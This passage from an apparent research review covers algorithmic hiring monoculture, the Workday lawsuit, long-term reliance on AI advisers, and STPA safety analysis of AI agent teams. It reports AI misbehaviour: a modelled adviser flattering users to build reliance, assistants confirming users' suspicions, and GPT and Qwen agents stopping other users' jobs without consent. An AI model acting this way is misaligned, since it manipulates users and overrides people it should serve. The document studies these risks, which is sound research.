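If every firm has the same ranking, the top applicant can choose among all 30 jobs, the next among 29, and so on. If applicants' preferences are random, those who are hired get about their third choice on average. When firms' rankings differ, applicants often get an offer from one firm but not from another they would prefer. In the simulation, the single shared model gave applicants the best matches, which confirmed a prediction that Peng and Garg, who co-wrote the paper, had made in earlier theoretical work. The shared model was also fairer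 to people who could send only a few applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

Firms did worst with a single shared model among the options that used language models. They did best with the latest models from several companies, which were more accurate than a random selection but also made more similar errors.

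These results are consistent with the opening example because the two make different assumptions about hiring. In the example, an employer that wrongly rejects someone doesn't have to hire anyone else, so shared errors increase the number of people shut out. In the matching market, every job gets filled, so when one person is rejected, someone else gets the offer. The first assumption better fits employers that use a fixed threshold for interviews, and the second better fits employers with a fixed number of vacancies.

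The average match also covers only the people who were hired. If the same 60 people look for work five times and the ranking never changes, the same 30 end up without a job every time. If firms make new, independent rankings each time, only about two people miss out all five times. Whether a shared ranking is acceptable therefore depends on how accurate it is, how long its errors last, and how much weight to give the people it ranks lowest.

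Separate human decisions aren't fully independent either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical reply to these worries, doubts that monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion. It also argues that a single algorithm could reduce or increase applicants' control over their prospects, since it may be harder to get past by honest effort but easier to game. The doubt about exclusion is reasonable if the alternative is a hundred recruiters with the same prejudice. But Bone and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between American employers. Where discrimination varies this much, replacing those employers' judgement with one biased model would remove applicants' chance of finding a fairer employer.

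### Workday and its customers

A lawsuit in California is testing who is responsible when one vendor's software helps many employers screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday rather than the employers. Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and says every application was unsuccessful. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

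In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the case continue. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate the job of rejecting or advancing candidates to its software. She gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers aren't guilty of intentional discrimination because they don't know what the tool does, so apparently nobody is liable unless the vendor is liable as their agent.

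In 2025, the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Lin treated Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" that could affect all of them, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. The order excludes people whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, because in that case Workday is no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet. The court treated the system as a common cause of decisions at many employers, but only provisionally, because at this stage the applicants had to make substantial allegations, not prove them.

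In June 2026, Lin mostly refused to dismiss new claims against Workday, including one that its software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies discriminating and says its tools don't make hiring decisions.

In November, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a broader class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. If Workday is right, the graph has several weaker common causes, and some applicants have no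 arrow from any of them.

Workday also points out that the applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Comparing these two groups of employers is the right approach, but the applicants are a poor sample because people who had been hired quickly had little reason to join the case. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

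So far, the case has established that a vendor can face a discrimination claim as the agent of many employers. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, or that it caused anyone's rejection, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow Lin's reasoning.

### What one employer's records cannot show

New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms. An audit of one employer can show how often a model is wrong and whether it treats older applicants worse, but not whether other employers are rejecting the same people. That overlap accounts for the entire difference between 0.1 people and 200,000 in the opening example, and it shows up only when the outcome measured is each person's set of results across the whole market.

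Linking real applications across employers would be difficult. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over employers' applicant data. The employers own the data, and their contracts with Workday restrict its access to it. The court also let Workday keep its bias tests of one feature confidential, because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice.

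A regulator could avoid much of this problem by running many employers' systems, with their actual settings, on the same test applications. Bone and colleagues recommend standard audits that measure how much employers' biases overlap. The test set should include people whom human experts have already judged qualified. The regulator could then count how many of these qualified people every system rejects, without mistaking agreement about unsuitable candidates for a shared error.

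## Long-term reliance on AI advice

Testing an AI assistant one answer at a time can miss harm that builds up over months of use, much as auditing employers one at a time misses the applicants that all of them reject. Someone who asks an assistant about every quarrel with a friend may get polite, sympathetic and plausible replies, any one of which a reviewer would probably approve. A year later, that person may be much less willing to hear the friend's side.

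Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. They attribute it to safety assessments concentrating on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

Harms from long-term reliance on AI advice can be hard to notice, attribute and measure. A dangerous answer leaves a record that anyone can inspect, but a slow loss of confidence leaves nothing comparable. People also bring their own troubles to a conversation. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be adding to the isolation, the isolation may be why they use it, or both. A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable score, but researchers studying people have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a length of time, and the average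 result can hide a group that fares badly.

Trials can miss harms that affect only a minority of users. They usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. If a chatbot harms one user in ten by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.05. A trial comparing two groups of 1,000 people would fail to detect an effect that small about four times in five.

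Li and colleagues are right that finding no unacceptable answers in a sample doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. They leave open whether sustained use causes harm. Good advice also changes what people think and do, and repeated use can teach or comfort them. Their main illustration, which they present as a mechanism to test, is a loop in which flattery brings users back, users disclose more about themselves, and the system exploits what they disclosed.

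### What conversation records show

The largest body of evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million real conversations with the assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. The paper counts users as "disempowered" if they come away from a conversation with false beliefs, adopt the assistant's moral judgements, or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. Because the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, using a language model to grade each conversation from none to severe.

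About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to lead the user to false beliefs. Typically, the user asked the assistant to confirm a suspicion and it did. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs that harm had happened were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a message the assistant had written and later regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have little reason to report it to the chatbot.

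In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the assistant changed, its users changed, or different people began leaving ratings.

For accumulative harm, the main weakness is that the researchers analysed every conversation separately, so 76 severe conversations in 100,000 could have come from 76 people or from one. The grading is also imprecise. The model's grades were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Severe cases are so rare that wrongly marking one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would produce about two-thirds of the total.

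### Trials lasting days or weeks

Conversation records can't show how the same people would have fared without the assistant. Randomised trials can estimate this better, because they assign people to treatments by chance.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But a study with about 90 people per group would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations roughly three times in four, so the result rules out only fairly large effects.

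A much bigger British trial found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of chatbot use either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, while another 1,506 people had only one conversation. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm and eager to form a relationship and others cold and formal.

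Participants initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. But the sadness grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of the increase may be an ordinary reaction to saying goodbye.

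The topic of the conversations affected reliance more than the chatbot's warmth did. Kirk and colleagues counted people as more reliant if they wanted to talk to the AI about problems between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions, but 8.6 points higher when people discussed emotional topics rather than politics. The gap between topics widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

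AI flattery has small effects of its own. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to use a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI, for three weeks. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one (0.19 standard deviations). People given the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). The researchers found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others or on their intellectual humility.

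Repeated use may make people more willing to take an AI's advice, even when it has no personal information about them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. Participants' willingness to take the advice rose by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, whether or not the model had personal information about them. Personalisation didn't increase the number of impossible suggestions people accepted in a test of over-reliance. Everyone in the trial used AI, so the rise could partly come from getting used to the daily routine.

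In a four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Results like these are easy to misread, because heavy use may have harmed people, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

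In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being among Character.AI users. This result is hard to interpret because nobody assigned them to use it, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the follow-up survey.

None of these trials lasted longer than about a month. They are evidence against rapid, widespread damage to people's social lives, but they can't show what a year of use does.

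### The endoscopy study

When people rely on AI, a loss of skill may become visible only once they work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors used it for some patients and not for others. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

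If the software caused that fall, experienced doctors lost part of a core skill within months. But the study was observational, and the patients or working conditions may have changed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so tiredness or haste could be responsible. The detection rate with the software was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. That favours Osmani's explanation, or a change in the patients, because lost skill alone shouldn't make doctors do worse with the software than they originally did without it. The study is a good reason to run a trial, but it is weak evidence that deskilling has occurred.

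### An equation for reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models the way reliance might build up. In each round, a person follows the adviser's message with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to the rule

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ),

where η is the share of the remaining gap to full reliance that a message closes, and δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round.

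In the simplest case, reliance starts at zero and never fades, and each use closes 5% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Reliance is then 5% after one use, 9.75% after two, and 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n. It reaches 64% after twenty uses, although no single use adds more than five percentage points. The outcome depends heavily on fading, which the accumulation operator in Wisakanto and colleagues' risk framework leaves out.

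| Reliance that fades each round | After 20 uses | After 100 uses | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 59% | 83% | 83% |
| 5% | 44% | 50% | 50% |

Oberman then asks when an adviser rewarded for users' approval would earn the most reward by building reliance. A flattering message is slightly less helpful than a plain answer, so it earns less approval now. But Oberman assumes that people who already rely on the adviser rate it more highly, so by building reliance, the message raises approval in every later round.

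In Oberman's example, a flattering message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes 1% of the gap between current and full reliance. Going from no reliance to full reliance adds one unit of approval per round, so the first flattering message adds about 0.01 units in each later round if reliance doesn't fade. If each round's approval counts γ times as much as the previous round's, these gains total 0.01γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds the initial loss when γ is above about 0.91.

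The adviser's best policy also depends on the length of the relationship. With γ at 0.95, a flattering message at the start of a 15-round session produces a later gain of 0.097, slightly less than the immediate loss. In a 16-round session, the later gain is 0.102, which exceeds the loss. The adviser therefore does best by building reliance in the longer session but not in the shorter one. With no limit on length, its best policy is to flatter for 64 rounds, until reliance reaches about 47%, and then give plain answers.

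Oberman also makes trajectory neglect precise by proving that a safety check at deployment can't limit the eventual loss of control. A rule that no message may shift behaviour by more than the current level of reliance is useless, because every message passes automatically. Someone who takes the advice 10% of the time won't be moved by it more often than that, but flattery can raise that percentage.

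A fixed cap on reliance would limit the fall in the outcome a person can secure even against a hostile adviser. However, the proven limit is loose, and at a γ of 0.95 it is uninformative for any cap of 5% or more. Regular resets can remove the incentive to flatter, but in the model a reset returns the person's reliance to its starting level, and wiping a chatbot's memory might not do that. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, yet users of the flattering version felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks.

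These results depend on the model's assumptions, and Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature". People in the model either obey a message or ignore it. They never learn from it, as a driver does when an unexpected direction leads them to guess that there is traffic ahead and pick another route. Their goals and unaided skills also stay the same. The thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data are only loosely consistent with the assumption that reliance raises approval, and none of the trials estimated η or δ.

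### When loneliness is both cause and effect

In a graph with a copy of each variable for each week, loneliness in week 1 affects chatbot use that week, and both affect loneliness in week 2, which affects use in week 2. This repeats each week until a final measure of distress. Low confidence follows the same pattern, since people who doubt their judgement may ask for more advice and then doubt themselves more.

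The graph represents this process well, but estimating its effects is difficult. In a hypothetical study of 2,000 people, a coin toss decides whether each person uses a chatbot heavily in week 1. By week 2, 60% of the heavy users are lonely, compared with 40% of the others. Everyone then chooses how much to use the chatbot in week 2, and 80% of the lonely people use it heavily, compared with 20% of the rest. Being lonely in week 2 adds 10 points to a person's final distress score, and heavy use in week 2 adds 1 point.

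Heavy use in both weeks therefore raises average distress by 3 points compared with heavy use in neither. Heavy use in week 1 adds two of those points by increasing loneliness, and heavy use in week 2 adds the third directly. Three ways of analysing the data give very different estimates.

| Comparison of heavy use in both weeks with heavy use in neither | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | 8.1 points |
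| Separate comparisons for lonely and other people | 1 point |
| Weighted averages | 3 points |

The raw averages exaggerate the harm because lonely people were more likely to choose the chatbot in week 2. The usual remedy is to compare lonely people only with other lonely people, which removes that bias but also hides the harm the chatbot did by making people lonely. It can even make heavy use look protective, because people who are lonely without having used the chatbot are more likely to have another reason for it, such as a bereavement, that may also raise their distress later.

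The weighted averages come from a marginal structural model, a method that James Robins and other epidemiologists developed for treatments that change over time. Each person is weighted by the inverse of the probability of the choice they made, given how lonely they were. Lonely people had an 80% chance of using the chatbot heavily in week 2, so each one who did counts as 1.25 people. People who weren't lonely had a 20% chance, so each heavy user among them counts as five.

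Of the people who used the chatbot heavily in both weeks, 480 were lonely and 80 were not. After weighting, they count as 600 lonely people and 400 others, the same mix as among everyone who used it heavily in week 1. Weighting the people who used it heavily in neither week gives 400 lonely people and 600 others. Loneliness no longer influences who uses the chatbot in week 2, but the extra loneliness from week 1 is still in the data, so comparing the two groups gives the correct 3 points.

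The researchers would have to measure loneliness, use and everything else that affects both use and distress every week. Missing one such factor, such as a bereavement, would bias their results. They would also need some people of every kind to make each choice. The weights multiply over time, so someone who makes a choice with a one-in-five probability four weeks in a row counts as 625 people, and a few such participants could determine the result.

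### Taking the system away at random

In a randomised withdrawal trial, everyone uses the system for, say, three months, and then researchers randomly assign people to keep it or lose it. On average the two groups have the same history, including events nobody recorded, such as bereavements, so a later difference between them comes from stopping, and researchers don't have to measure every cause of use. Researchers need to follow people long enough to distinguish a brief sense of loss, like the sadness in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial, from a lasting change.

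Both groups used the system for three months, so comparing them can't show how that use affected the doctors. To find out whether doctors lose skill, a trial would also need a group that never had the software. After the three months, all the doctors would examine similar patients without it. If those who had used it found fewer adenomas than those who never had, that would mean they had lost some skill. Continuing to test the doctors who stopped using it would show how quickly the skill came back. Keeping workloads the same in every group would address Osmani's objection.

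### When an institution can't go back

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss becomes serious if people need the skill to judge whether the system that replaced it is right, or to carry on when that system fails. Institutions can lose such a skill even if none of their members forgets anything.

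A hypothetical hospital has 20 endoscopists who can all work well without software, and it needs eight of them to run its service safely if the software fails. Each year two of them leave, and the hospital replaces them with doctors who trained with the software and can't work well without it. After six years the hospital has exactly the eight it needs, and after seven it has six. Detection rates with the software may look normal throughout. As with the law firms, the harm has a threshold, but the hospital also loses the people who could have taught the skill to others.

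Oberman acknowledges that the model leaves out this kind of decline and that neither a cap on reliance nor a reset would stop it. To represent it, a graph needs a separate variable for unaided skill in each year, with arrows from earlier use, training and staff turnover. In such a graph, switching off the software in year 1 returns the hospital to roughly its old detection rate, but switching it off in year 7 leaves patients worse off than before the software existed. A risk model that assigns a fixed probability to "doctors take over if the software fails" would not capture that change.

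Work schedules can create dependence too. If the software lets a hospital book twice as many patients, even fully skilled doctors may be unable to cope without it. A manager could limit its use, but Oberman points out that the people who enforce such limits may use it themselves, a problem that would be much harder to escape if a whole society depended on AI.

A hospital could draw lots each week to decide which doctors work without the software. This would give doctors practice and serve as a continuous, small-scale trial of how well they perform without it. But if the software helps doctors find more adenomas, some patients would get a worse examination, and the hospital would have to decide how much of that risk to accept to preserve the doctors' skill.

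## Safety analysis of AI agents working in teams

A team of AI agents can produce dangerous work even when every agent does its assigned part, much as a hospital can lose a skill without any of its doctors forgetting anything.

Suppose a hospital asks a team of agents for a program that checks blood tests every hour and lists patients who urgently need a doctor because their potassium is dangerously high. A manager agent divides the work among three coding agents. The first writes a reading module, which takes in the laboratory's records and discards any whose result isn't a number. The second writes a selection module, which picks out patients with a result above 6. The third writes a module that prints the list.

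All three modules do what the manager asked and pass their tests. But the laboratory's machine can't measure potassium above 10, so it records such results as ">10". The reading module discards these results because they aren't numbers, so the patients in the most danger never appear on the list.

### Control instead of broken parts

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an accident in which the sensors, software and engines all worked as designed. The Mars Polar Lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down at touchdown. Sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

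STAMP, Leveson's accident model, treats such an accident as a failure of control. A controller is a person, program or organisation that tries to keep a process within safe limits. It influences the process through control actions and learns about it through feedback. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the process's state, and a rule for choosing actions based on that picture. On the lander, the controller was the landing software, the control action was shutting down the engines, and the feedback came from the legs. The software's process model wrongly represented the lander as being on the ground.

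Methods that look for a broken part, such as fault trees, divide a system into components, estimate how often each fails, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the components behave the same together as they do separately and there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. They don't reject the older methods entirely, since a chain of failures is one way control can break down. They also report that in comparisons, STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost. That claim comes from STPA's developers, so it deserves some caution.

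### STPA in four steps

An analysis of the hospital's program starts with losses, which are outcomes that a stakeholder wants to avoid. Here the loss is death or injury from untreated high potassium. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. The hazard here is that the list omits a patient with a dangerous result. The analyst assumes that nobody notices the result, although a nurse might. The safety constraint is the reverse of the hazard, so it requires the list to include every patient with a dangerous result.

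The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which control actions run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The hospital is at the top, followed by the manager agent, which assigns modules and releases the program, then the coding agents, and then the program. The diagram already shows a gap, because each coding agent reports to the manager on its own module but no agent reports on the whole program.

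Unlike an acyclic causal graph, a control structure is full of loops, and it contains much less information about what will happen. An arrow from the manager to a coding agent means only that the manager can give instructions, which the agent may not follow.

The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong for the circumstances, badly timed, or applied for the wrong length of time.

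| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The manager doesn't ask anyone to test the joined modules |
| Wrong | The manager releases the program while it discards off-scale results |
| Badly timed | The manager releases the program before the coding agents have tried it on real records |
| Too short | The manager checks the list against laboratory records for a day, then stops before an off-scale result comes in |
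| Too long | The manager leaves a filter for test patients switched on after release |

Finally, the analyst looks for scenarios that would explain each unsafe action. The manager might release a program that discards off-scale results because it has a report that each of the three modules passed its tests, and infers that the whole program works. It gets no feedback to correct this inference, because the reading module discards records silently. Perhaps a coding agent noticed the problem but had instructions to work only on its own module. Or the manager's decision rule may be at fault, if the rule is to release the program as soon as all three modules are finished. STPA also covers correct control actions that are not carried out, for example because an order to keep off-scale results never reaches the coding agent.

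Each scenario suggests a safeguard. For example, the reading module could report every record it discards, and the manager could refuse to release the program until someone has explained each one. Analysts can get stuck at this stage. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure that would also help reviewers find gaps.

A fault tree for the same hazard would start with a patient missing from the list and branch into failures of the three modules. Since none of them fails, the tree would probably omit the problem. An analyst could add the event "the machine records something other than a number", but would have to think of it first. With STPA, the analyst is more likely to think of it, because the method involves asking what the manager would need to know to be sure the list was complete.

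### Which safeguard should come first?

Suppose the analysis also finds that the list could be late if the hospital's network goes down, and the hospital can afford only one safeguard before launch. If off-scale results come in 20 times a year and a network failure delays an urgent case once in five years, fixing the reading module prevents 100 times as many dangerous incidents. STPA doesn't supply those frequencies. Its users can rank hazards by the losses they lead to, but that doesn't help here because both problems lead to the same loss.

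Leveson and Thomas deliberately leave out likelihoods. They argue that estimating a failure probability requires failures to be random, which software errors and human decisions are not. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, reports that Leveson has even argued that probability is unknowable.

This argument is less convincing for teams of AI agents than for conventional software. A team may write a different program each time it is given the same task, so researchers can run the team many times and count how often the result is dangerous, at least on tasks they have thought to test.

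### Teams that overlook sepsis

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

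Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but a program that stayed within budget could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents had to decide how far to favour patients over the budget. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that their program caught.

Each team had a manager and eight coders, who could not message one another. Every agent in a team used the same model as the single agent the team was compared with, so a difference in training could not have made the team's members less careful. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each about 30 times in each arrangement.

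The team's safety score was 59 percentage points below the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation and attract as many views as possible. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A developer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or from the same team's results on the other task.

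Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. One change made a coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to edit any part of it. Another had the manager publish a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table shows the average change in safety score across the five models, compared with the original team.

| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
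|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Safety lead | +26.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Safety specification | +15.2 points | +5.3 points |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 points | +8.5 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |

The combination was the most reliable, although it closed only about two-thirds of the average gap on the news task. The safety lead alone had a large effect on the sepsis task and almost none on the news task. Group chat helped only some models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for that safety did not reliably close the gap either.

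The researchers also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams using Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. Most of the other models had a smaller gap between teams and single agents to begin with.

A program that treated every patient for sepsis would have a safety score of 100%, at four times the intended cost, so the score doesn't measure how good a program is. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's compromise as their target because it shows what the same model does when given the whole problem. This comparison is sensible, but it doesn't establish that the single agent's compromise is the right one.

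### Diffusion of responsibility

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. To look for this in the teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and note whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any noticed harm, and whether any tried to fix it.

With Mythos Preview on the sepsis task, teams did all three less often than single agents. When the researchers adjusted for these behaviours across the five models, the average gap on that task fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, a reduction of 84%. On the news task, the gap fell only from 12.4 points to 10.4, a drop that was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to explain much of the sepsis gap but little of the news gap.

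Even the 84% is not a clean causal estimate. The researchers assigned team arrangements at random but left testing the program up to the agents, so runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The model that labelled the records was also given each run's final score beforehand. This could have made it more likely to find neglect in runs that ended badly, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

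The safety specification seems to work differently. Only 6% of its benefit on the sepsis task was associated with changes in testing or in noticing or fixing problems. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious within their own modules. This would explain why it combined well with a safety lead, who dealt with problems between modules.

### Structure as a variable

Investigators of human disasters cannot rerun a project such as Mars Polar Lander with a different organisation chart, so they have to infer the effect of an organisation's structure from a few cases that differ in many other ways. With AI agents, researchers can keep the model, task and data the same and change only which agents talk to each other or what each may edit. They can then treat structure as a variable in a causal graph and intervene on it, so the average difference in outcomes between structures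 is the effect of changing the structure.

This also lets researchers separate explanations that normally go together. Group chat gives agents more information about each other's work without giving any of them more authority. Telling all eight coders that they are responsible spreads the duty among them, while appointing a safety lead assigns it to one agent. In the sepsis experiment, concentrating responsibility worked better than spreading it.

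Google DeepMind's definition of structural risk excludes harms that correcting a single system would prevent. Here, new instructions for one coder, passed on by the manager, removed the average sepsis gap. But these instructions gave that coder authority over everyone else's modules, so they changed the relations within the team as well as one agent's behaviour. An analyst could therefore reasonably classify the harm as structural or not. For someone choosing a safeguard, knowing which change works is more useful than settling the classification.

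### Agents that serve different users

The agents in those teams had a common task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something. It compared these groups with a single agent that acted for everybody, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The groups did worse in every setting.

The largest gap was in a setting where 4 to 16 researchers each gave an agent a queue of jobs to run overnight. The agents shared one computing budget, which was too small to run all the jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

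Agents also became less active as groups grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Lower participation went with lower scores, though holding back might be considerate when other people's jobs are more urgent. Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own, and telling it to rank everyone's jobs by value, raised Claude groups of four and eight above the coordinator's score, but not groups of sixteen.

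On their own initiative, OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent several times a night, while Opus 5 never did. Nights with such interference usually ended with higher scores. A measure of total value would count this as an improvement, although the users whose jobs were stopped or cut back might disagree.

Having a lead agent did not help when personal assistants shared a food order or a booking. One user in each group had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In at least 94% of cases, someone sent this request to the agent that completed the order, but the message reached that agent's context in time in only 47% to 67%. When it did not, in STAMP's terms, the agent's process model was out of date and its control action came too early.

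Paliskara and colleagues reran orders in which Opus 5 agents had failed to honour the request. The reruns succeeded 46% of the time with no changes, 47% when only a lead could complete the order, and 73% when the ordering system blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages.

Agents had a different problem at a fully booked clinic, where they had to move routine appointments to make room for urgent patients. Opus 5 agents succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the coordinator. They did better without direct messages than with them, so more communication didn't help. They often had the relevant facts but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. Stricter instructions about booking raised their success rate to 95%. The coordinator's 84% was measured without those instructions, so comparing the two figures slightly favors the Opus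 5 agents.

These results support STPA's practice of identifying why a control action went wrong before choosing a remedy. No controller was responsible for the whole computing budget, feedback on the shared orders came late, and the clinic used a poor decision rule. Adding a leader would have helped with the budget but not with the orders.

One weakness of the experiments is that replacing a group with a coordinator changes both who decides and what the decision-maker knows, since the coordinator received everyone's requests together. The tests of the mitigations give better evidence about particular causes, because most mitigations change fewer things at once.

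### Applying STPA to AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA needs changing for AI by applying it to three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They then wrote guidelines called PHASE.

The four steps stayed the same, but each had to be adapted. Losses had to include harms such as reduced privacy or creativity as well as injury. The researchers drew the system's boundaries around the processes of developing and using a model, because developers have more direct control over the data and design than over what the model learns. They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. The sepsis warning system gives advice if doctors may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital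 requires them to act on its warnings. The list of scenarios had to include cases where retraining or new uses change what a system does faster than its safeguards change.

Rismani and colleagues found several hazards that arose from interactions between components. The sepsis model might be acceptably accurate when tested alone, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood its warning. Developers of the image generators used data that other people had collected earlier, and the two groups gave each other no feedback. Rismani and colleagues argue that tracing a harm through the control structure can show whether it came from the data, the model, its use, or a combination. This makes STPA better suited than a single risk pathway to harms that build up from several small faults.

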